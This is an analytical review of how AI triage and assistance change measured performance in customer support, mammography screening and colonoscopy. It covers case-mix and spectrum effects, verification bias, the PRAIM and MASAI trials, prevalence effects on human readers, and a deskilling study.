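Whether online banking raises or lowers the bank's costs depends on the cost of each lookup. Excluding the online transactions, the monthly cost falls from 3.62 to 3.37. At 10 lookups a month, online banking would save money if each lookup cost less than about 2.5 percent of what a branch transaction costs. The bank put the figure at 9 percent, including equipment and other costs that don't rise with every lookup. A bank today might well get a different result from the same customer behaviour.

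The size of the increase in demand is also uncertain. Campbell and Frei's statistical model estimates that total transactions rose 28 percent, but the raw monthly average for active users more than doubled, from 8.4 to 17.5. The cost estimate uses the larger, raw number of online transactions. For call centres, the model estimates a 4 percent increase, but the raw averages rose by the same small amount among active users, occasional users and non-users.

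The length of a study matters too. By the model's estimates, active users made about 16 percent more branch transactions than non-users in the first three months, but only about 5 percent more in months 10 to 12. An evaluation that stopped after three months would have overstated the lasting effect, and some of the early visits may have come from people getting used to the service. Customers also chose when to start banking online, and some may have started because they were about to need the bank more, which matching on past behaviour can't rule out.

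### Recent studies without labels for both groups

The case-mix problem mostly disappears when an AI helps workers instead of taking cases from them. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an AI of this kind that Alibaba also tested. They divided workers into five groups and found that its effect on response time ranged from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. Workers kept all their chats, so the AI could not have produced these differences by removing the easy ones.

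The average effect of AI help depends on the kinds of chat a company receives. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues report that the AI's help improved speed and customers' mood in some chats but worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down. A company with many such customers would see less benefit from the same tool.

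*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without a chatbot. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, and less skilled agents then took longer with the customers they received. The review attributes the slowdown to harder cases. That explanation is reasonable, but to test it the researchers would need labels showing which customers in the group without the chatbot it would have filtered out.

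Before-and-after studies also miss what happens before a case reaches a person if they start counting only then. *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) compared the seven months before and after a company that sells software to other businesses replaced its scripted chatbot with a conversational AI. After the change, more requests reached the staff, a larger share of them involved troubleshooting, and resolution improved after a transition period. These findings are early, and the figures have not been published.

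The extra requests could mean that the AI resolved less than the old bot, but they could also come from customers who used to give up on the old bot, or from growth in the company's business. The improvement in resolution is also hard to interpret. If troubleshooting is harder than the other work, the staff improved more than the figures show, but if the AI passes staff easy requests that the old bot used to lose, some of the improvement comes from the change in the mix of requests. Tracking everyone who contacted the bot and what happened to them would remove much of this uncertainty.

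Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues run the support system of an Indian online internship programme. In *What Students Actually Ask* (2026), they classified all 4,093 queries that students sent between May and July 2026. An AI assistant that answers only from a list of approved FAQs receives each query first. It resolved 23 percent of queries about enrolling and 8 percent of questions about procedures, but only 1.3 percent of queries about the progress of a student's own application, which depend on information that a stored answer doesn't contain, such as whether anyone has approved the student's certificate.

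This is strong selection by type, yet it hardly changed the mix of work left over. Because the assistant resolved only 3.6 percent of all queries, progress queries rose from 20.4 percent of the total to just 20.8 percent of the remainder. An AI has to take a sizeable share of the work before its choice of cases can move the staff's averages much. (The automatic classification was right for about three quarters of the queries that the researchers checked, and it left 22 percent unclassified, so these shares are approximate.)

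The programme's response times are a misleading measure of skill. Queries typically closed within 15 minutes when fellow students answered them, compared with 47 hours when an administrator answered directly. But students chose which queries to answer, and administrators closed most of theirs in batches, so the 47 hours partly depends on when they processed a batch. The records allow a small but fairer comparison using 47 questions that students sent more than once in identical words. Staff or students linked some copies of these questions to an FAQ entry and resolved others without one. The copies of each question, 183 queries in all, have the same wording, so differences in how long they took can't come from what the student wrote.

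## How triage alters accuracy and safety figures in medical screening

Screening programmes look for disease in people who have no symptoms, so most people they examine are healthy. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the programme recalls a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. An AI that sorts the mammograms first can spare radiologists much of this reading. It also changes the figures programmes use to judge radiologists, because the mammograms they still read include a higher proportion of cancers and a lower proportion of obviously healthy breasts.

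### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that a share *p* of the women screened have cancer. This is the prevalence. Programmes commonly report five measures:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *Se* | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | |
| Specificity, *Sp* | Share of women without cancer whom it does not recall | |
| Detection rate | Cancers found, as a share of all women screened | *p* × *Se* |
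| Recall rate | Women recalled, as a share of all women screened | *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | Detection rate / recall rate |

The detection rate, recall rate and positive predictive value all contain the prevalence, *p*, so they change with it even if radiologists judge every mammogram as they did before. Sensitivity and specificity don't contain *p*, but they aren't fixed properties of a test or a reader, because they depend on the *spectrum* of cases, meaning how obvious the cancers are and how suspicious the healthy breasts look.

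*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most diseases come in degrees, and that tests err most often on people close to the line between having the disease and not having it. In its example, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared hospital patients who had infections with patients at an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97 percent. Another, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. If 10 percent of the doctor's patients have an infection, the first study's figures imply that 78 percent of positive results are correct, and the second's imply only 50 percent.

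Triage usually changes both disease prevalence and the spectrum of patients, because the healthy people it removes are the ones who look healthiest. Usher-Smith and colleagues raised prevalence in one simulation by moving the whole population closer to the threshold for disease. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, although the test was the same.

### An example with 10,000 mammograms

Suppose that 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. Without AI, readers recall 300 women, including 48 of the 60 with cancer. An AI then clears 5,700 mammograms, which nobody reads. These include 3 cancers, of which readers would have found 2, and 60 healthy women whom they would have recalled. Readers judge the other 4,300 exactly as they would have done without the AI. (In practice, people may read differently when cancers are more common.)

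| | All women, before | Mammograms still read | All women, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 10,000 | 4,300 | 10,000 |
| Cancers present | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| Cancers found | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Detection rate, per 1,000 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Recall rate | 3.0% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 16.0% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 80.7% | 76.7% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 95.5% | 98.1% |

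Readers find more than twice as many cancers per 1,000 mammograms they read, but the programme finds two fewer in total. The readers' sensitivity and specificity are also misleading, because each moves in the opposite direction from the programme's. The readers' sensitivity rises slightly because they would have found only two thirds of the cancers that the AI cleared, compared with four fifths of all cancers, while the programme's sensitivity falls. The readers' specificity falls because the remaining healthy women's mammograms look more suspicious, while the programme's rises because it recalls 60 fewer healthy women.

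The AI's own figures can also make it look better than it is. Of the mammograms it cleared, 99.95 percent showed no cancer. But if it had cleared 5,700 at random, 99.4 percent would have shown none, and about 34 women with cancer would have been cleared. Cancer is so rare among the women screened that almost any way of clearing mammograms is right nearly all the time. A more useful measure is how many cancers the AI missed. It cleared 3 of the 60, and readers would have caught 2 of those 3.

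The distortion appears in real data even without AI. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third, the arbitrator, decided only the cases on which they disagreed, about 3 percent of the total. First readers had a sensitivity of 63.5 percent and a specificity of 97.7 percent, while arbitrators had a sensitivity of 91.2 percent and a specificity of 52.5 percent.

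Every healthy woman in arbitration had already worried one reader. This explains why the arbitrators' false alarm rate in these figures was about 20 times as high, although they were usually the most experienced radiologists. Case selection also explains their high sensitivity, since a cancer that neither reader noticed would not normally reach them.

The published rates imply that about 5.5 percent of the arbitrated mammograms showed cancer, compared with 0.8 percent overall. If prevalence had been the only difference, a reader as sensitive and specific as the first readers would have had a positive predictive value of about 62 percent in arbitration, but the arbitrators' was 10 percent. Adjusting for prevalence alone would therefore have made the arbitrators look far worse than the first readers, even though most of the difference came from the spectrum of cases.

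### Missed cancers appear later

*Verification bias* arises when a test result determines who gets the follow-up tests that would show whether the result was right. A woman recalled after a mammogram has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, but a woman whose mammogram the AI clears has no further tests, so any cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screening that did not detect it.

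In the example, the programme knows of 46 cancers once the recalled women have been tested. The AI had passed all 46 to the readers, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 percent. Its true sensitivity is 95 percent, because it cleared the mammograms of three other women with cancer, and nobody read them. Unless the programme audits a random sample of cleared mammograms, it may have to wait years to find out.

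Verification bias can also make an AI look worse than it is. Kühl and colleagues ran an AI retrospectively on the Danish mammograms, with its threshold set to match the first readers' specificity. First readers had flagged 84.9 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the AI flagged 78.4 percent. But radiologists had decided which women to recall, so this comparison left out every cancer that only the AI would have caught. When the researchers added the interval cancers found during follow-up, the figures were 63.5 and 62.6 percent, not a significant difference. The AI had flagged 117 of the 558 interval cancers, and first readers only 39. Without the follow-up, those 117 would have counted as the AI's false alarms.

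The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. The Danish researchers counted cancers diagnosed within 24 months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service, used 39 months and found a sensitivity of 43.7 percent for first readers and 54.1 percent for the AI. A longer follow-up adds cancers that were hard to see at screening or had not yet formed, so the first readers' low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that British readers are worse than Danish ones.

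For the same reason, a count of interval cancers includes more than screening errors. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes a second look at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31 percent of the cases and nothing suspicious in the rest, even in hindsight. Comparing interval cancers between two similar groups of women is still informative, since cancers that grow after screening should be about as common in both.

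### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM, the largest field study in this section, compared groups that already differed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the study, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

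The AI tagged mammograms as "normal" when it rated them highly unsuspicious. It also provided a *safety net* alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw these features only in the AI's viewing software, and for each mammogram they could choose between it and their usual viewer. A mammogram belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

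During the study, radiologists told the researchers that the AI's tags were influencing which viewer they used. The tags appeared in the worklist, and some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the usual one for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a feature for enlarging all four images at once, and because a consensus conference went more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same software. As a result, 59.4 percent of the AI group's mammograms had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3 percent of the control group's, so the control group had proportionally more of the mammograms likely to show cancer.

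Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis plan and used simulations to find a method that could correct the bias. The AI had also scored the control group's mammograms, so every woman had a shadow label that the researchers could adjust for. They also adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram, since some used the AI far more than others.

For each combination of readers and tag, they estimated the probability *e* that a mammogram would be in the AI group (its *propensity score*). They then used *overlap weighting*, which gives each AI-group mammogram a weight of 1 − *e* and each control-group mammogram a weight of *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of 100 similar mammograms, those 90 get a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10 get 0.9 each, so each group has a total weight of 9. A pair who used it for 50 of 100 adds 25 to each group, and a pair who always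 used it adds nothing. The weighted groups have the same mix of readers and tags, but the results mainly describe radiologists who used both viewers.

| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

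Before adjustment, the AI seemed to find slightly more cancers but lead to many more recalls. After adjustment, it was associated with 17.6 percent more cancers detected (margin of error 5.7 to 30.8 percent) and about the same number of recalls. The adjustment also reversed the comparison of positive predictive values.

The AI group had more mammograms tagged "normal", which should have lowered its recall rate, but its unadjusted rate was higher than the control group's. The tags alone therefore can't explain the change in recalls. The more likely reason is that radiologists who used the AI almost all the time also recalled many women. After weighting, which reduces these radiologists' influence, the AI group's recall rate fell from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000, while the control group's hardly changed.

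The detection result stayed at 17.6 percent when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. In a placebo analysis, where a sound method should find no effect, they found a difference of 0.8 percent and concluded that no confounding remained. But the margin of error ran from −9.9 to +11.6 percent, so the analysis could have missed a bias more than half the size of the main result.

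Part of the gain came from the safety net rather than from sorting. Radiologists in the AI group accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12 percent of the cancers in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some.

More detection is not always better for patients. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and in some women never will. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. PRAIM also left interval cancers to later follow-up, so it could not measure sensitivity. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected about 70 to 72 percent of cancers in 2011–2016.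 If that still holds, standard screening misses about 2.3 cancers for every 5.7 it finds. PRAIM's published results don't show whether the AI reduced that number.

### Leaving the "normal" mammograms unread

Across both groups, the AI tagged 56.7 percent of mammograms as normal. The researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group, where radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. If those times applied throughout the programme, the tagged mammograms would make up 57 percent of the readings but only 43 percent of the reading time. Removing them would raise the average reading time by 31 percent, from 51 seconds to 67, even if radiologists read each mammogram at the same speed. Radiologists may also have read the tagged mammograms quickly partly because they had seen the tag. In that case, the same mammograms would take longer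 to read without AI, and leaving them unread would save more time.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the AI group's tagged mammograms. They treated all of those women as healthy and excluded any recalls or cancer detections among them. This hypothetical programme would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the control group and recalled 15 percent fewer women.

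The comparison combines a gain from the safety net with a loss from leaving mammograms unread. The loss looks small because the advantage in detection falls only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms with the tag. If they had read only the other 105,848, their unadjusted detection rate would have risen from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000 mammograms read, even though they would have missed those 20 cancers.

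The tagged mammograms in the AI group may contain more cancers than the 0.13 per 1,000 that radiologists found. In the control group, radiologists found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, or they may have switched to their usual viewer when a tagged mammogram looked suspicious. With so few cancers, chance could also account for much of the difference. Nobody can count the cancers missed in either group until the follow-up is complete.

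### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

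*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29 percent per woman screened. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the control group's 109,692. Dividing cancers by readings instead of women would give 5.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 2.4 in the control group, and the increase would appear to be 131 percent instead of 29 percent.

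| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| How women came to be in the AI group | Radiologists' choice | Random assignment |
| Radiologists per mammogram, with AI | Two | One or two |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Positive predictive value, with and without AI | 17.9% and 14.9% | 30.5% and 25.5% |
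| In situ cancers as a share of the extra cancers | About 60% | 30% |

The PRAIM figures are the adjusted ones. MASAI, a randomised trial, also found more cancers without a significant rise in recalls, which makes it less likely that PRAIM's result came from confounding. The two programmes use AI differently, so the sizes of the effects may differ. At least one radiologist read each mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test what happens when nobody reads one.

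*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

The 12 percent fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI *non-inferior* if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and they could. But in the example with 10,000 mammograms, the AI raised the number of missed cancers from 12 to 14, a 17 percent increase. If all the missed cancers became interval cancers, a trial with MASAI's result could not rule out an increase of that size.

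Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have come to light before the next round. Some would have turned up at that round or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused any trouble. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4 percent, preserving more than two thirds of the improvement.

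The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, which is encouraging. To find out how many of the extra cancers mattered, researchers will need to compare later screening rounds, when early detection should leave fewer cancers to find. A much larger trial could also give a firmer answer on interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November 2026 is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

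### Why fewer readings free little of radiologists' time

A 44 percent reduction in readings may free much less than 44 percent of radiologists' time, because reading screening mammograms can be a small share of their work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated the saving for Norway's national screening programme if AI replaced one of the two readers of every mammogram. The country's 16 breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions and performed about 247,000 screenings in 2024. At one minute per reading, all the readings took 6.5 years of full-time work, or 9 percent of the radiologists' total, so halving them would save 4.5 percent of their working time.

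Radiologists spend most of their time on other work, including seeing women who come to the centres with symptoms. The researchers' estimate of a minute per reading is also generous. The measured average was 41 seconds, excluding readings of more than 10 minutes, which were probably interrupted. At that speed, the saving would be about 3 percent. At a minute per reading, the saving ranges from about 2.5 percent at a centre with ten positions to 10 percent at one where two positions cover nearly 16,000 screenings a year.

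Screening also includes consensus meetings, which took 2.9 years of work, and examinations of recalled women, which took 6.2, almost as much as all the readings. Hovda and colleagues allowed an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, so one extra recall uses the time saved by avoiding 60 readings. In 2024, Norway recalled 3.2 percent of the women screened. If AI raised that to about 4.8 percent, the extra examinations would use all the time saved, and at 5.5 percent radiologists would have more work than before.

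By the same estimates, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI's AI group saved about 807 hours, while its 83 extra recalls added about 83 hours of work. The true saving was probably smaller, because the AI mostly removed second readings of low-risk mammograms, which tend to be quick. In PRAIM's hypothetical scenario, leaving the tagged mammograms unread would save two radiologists about 12 hours between them for every 1,000 women, and recalling 5.7 fewer women would save nearly 6 hours more.

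## Whether people perform differently on the cases left to them

The example with 10,000 mammograms assumed that radiologists judge the remaining mammograms exactly as they would have done without AI. In practice, taking cases away from people may also change how they handle the rest. Suppose the radiologists notice that cancer has become more common in their pile, and become readier to recall women. They find 50 of the 57 remaining cancers instead of 46, and recall 300 healthy women instead of 192. (Both changes are invented.)

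| | Before AI | With AI, same judgement | With AI, readier to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' sensitivity | 80.0% | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Readers' specificity | 97.5% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Cancers the programme finds | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| Healthy women recalled | 252 | 192 | 300 |

The difference between the first and second columns comes only from the change in case mix, while the difference between the second and third comes from a change in how people work. Both changes raise the readers' sensitivity, but one increases the number of cancers found and the other decreases it. A programme that has only the first and third columns cannot separate the two effects without knowing how people would handle the same cases under both conditions.

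### Rare targets are easier to miss

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

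Researchers disagree about the cause. The older explanation is that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, which would produce more misses but fewer false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues instead that people's attention drifts when they seldom find anything. If that is right, an AI that removes healthy cases could help people find more targets without raising more false alarms.

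Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, gave radiologists the same mammograms at two levels of cancer prevalence. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1 percent of cases then showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, so half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent in the session. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 percent, but the change was not significant.

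A difference in case mix cannot explain this result, because the mammograms were identical. The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, though. Evans and colleagues expect that, if anything, the radiologists would have tried harder for real patients. But a false alarm in an experiment harms nobody, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer.

A Swedish study found a larger change in both directions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms without knowing that half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

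| | Original screening | Reread without AI | Reread with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and lowered their threshold for recall without meaning to. The radiologists recalled 193 more women than the original screening had, and found 75 more cancers. If they had instead recalled the same women as the original screening, plus 193 chosen at random from the rest, they would have found about 55 more. So most of the gain in sensitivity could have come from recalling more women in a group where cancer was common, with little improvement in telling cancers from healthy breasts. The study also used different radiologists, who lacked the earlier mammograms and patient histories that the original ones could consult.

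The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, and its advice moved the radiologists' results back towards those of ordinary screening. They mostly used the advice to change positive readings to negative, and in roughly a third of those reversals the woman had cancer.

Triage raises prevalence much less than these experiments did, from 0.6 to 1.3 percent in the example with 10,000 mammograms. Evans and colleagues inserted cases that raised prevalence from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and thought this was unlikely to affect how radiologists read. The invented table therefore probably shows a larger change in behaviour than would occur in a real programme. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn of the opposite change where radiologists read a separate low-risk list. Cancer is even rarer there, so they may miss more of it.

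How often each kind of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI could raise the overall prevalence of cancer in the mammograms left to people and still leave some signs of cancer very rare.

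### Knowing that the AI has passed on a case

People who receive an escalated case often know that the AI did not handle it, and this may affect their judgement. In *selective prediction*, an AI withholds answers that are likely to be wrong and asks a person to decide. Researchers usually simulate its benefits by assuming that the person decides as they would without the AI. The threshold rule for dividing work rests on a similar assumption, that a person's expected error on a case is the same however the case reached them.

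*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the AI's predictions or a version that withheld those likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

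The results below cover only the predictions that the second version withheld, about nine in ten of which were wrong:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who did not need a treatment and got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Average difficulty rating, from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

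Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra undertreatment. Simulating this would have meant assuming that accuracy returned to 62 percent, a gain of 12 percentage points over showing the predictions, but the actual gain was 5 points. The remaining gap in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in undertreatment was.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions for which the AI showed a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools at work and by only 2 among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

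The difficulty ratings are weaker evidence, because the differences are small and the researchers did not test them for significance. If the differences are real, they come from how the clinicians perceived the cases, since all three conditions drew on the same set of patients. Support desk staff might likewise rate escalated requests as harder partly because the AI had escalated them.

Every clinician first judged the cases without AI, so practice or tiredness during the survey could have affected comparisons with that baseline. Neither would explain differences between the two randomised groups.

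### Fatigue, spare time and lack of practice

Easy cases may give people a rest between hard ones. If an AI takes the easy cases, staff could tire sooner and make more mistakes on cases they once handled well. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' later session read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than in ordinary work. One session cannot show what happens after months of such days. An employer could test for this effect by comparing the same type of case early and late in a shift, before and after the AI was introduced.

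A lighter load might also let people spend longer on each case, but at Taobao, workers took slightly less time on the chats the AI did not handle, apparently because they had fewer chats at once. The effect may depend on whether people work on one case at a time or several.

People may also lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call *deskilling*. When an AI takes over the easy cases, staff keep practising on the hard ones, so any loss should show up first in routine work, perhaps on a day when the AI is out of service. An AI that helps with every case could weaken a wider range of skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, on colonoscopy, that directly measured skill loss after exposure to AI.

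### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to judge their skill. But like the detection rate in breast screening, it also depends on how many patients have an adenoma or cancer.

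In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

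| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who regularly use AI come to rely on it and are less motivated and focused without it. If so, randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI. In the later period, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but both rates are lower than the rate before AI was introduced.

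This explanation is more about attention than forgotten skills. The endoscopists still performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies in the study without AI, so they kept getting plenty of practice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that endoscopists using AI may practise detection less and shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommend that endoscopists regularly work with the AI switched off.

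### Different patients or a heavier workload

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, within weeks of the AI's introduction. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of patients in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the comparison involves a change in who was examined as well as the introduction of AI.

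The recorded differences between patients do not explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma (the share of colonoscopies that found one divided by the share that did not) were 30 percent lower for the later patients before adjusting for age and sex, and 31 percent lower after.

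The groups could still differ in unrecorded ways, as Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. She also finds it unclear whether the date of examination determined the group for every patient in the later period. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. It is hard to guess whether reaching further into the waiting list would raise or lower the rate, since patients with alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss had adenomas less often than the others.

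The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3 percent. If the only problem was poorer detection when the AI was off, this rate should have been at least as high as the original 28.4 percent. The drop suggests that something else, such as a change in patients, lowered both later rates. But the 3-point difference could be chance, and relying on the AI might also make endoscopists less careful while it is on.

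Two further results support different explanations. Patients with any detected adenomas had an average of 1.9 in both periods. If endoscopists had started missing individual adenomas at random, that average should have fallen to about 1.6, by a rough calculation, whereas a fall in the share of patients with adenomas would leave it unchanged. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy also stayed the same, which fits endoscopists missing small growths better than it fits patients being healthier. Neither figure is precise enough to show which explanation is right.

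Osmani suggests that the near doubling of colonoscopies could have left doctors rushed or tired. But the count includes only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the centres had room for more of them because they had stopped screening, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. Zhou notes that withdrawal time could considerably affect the detection rate.

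The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4. The women therefore accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Bhuta, a doctor quoted by The Hospitalist, said that his own rate could vary by 8 percent or more by chance in a sample this small. Chance could explain why some endoscopists' rates fell further than others', but it is less likely to explain the fall across the whole group.

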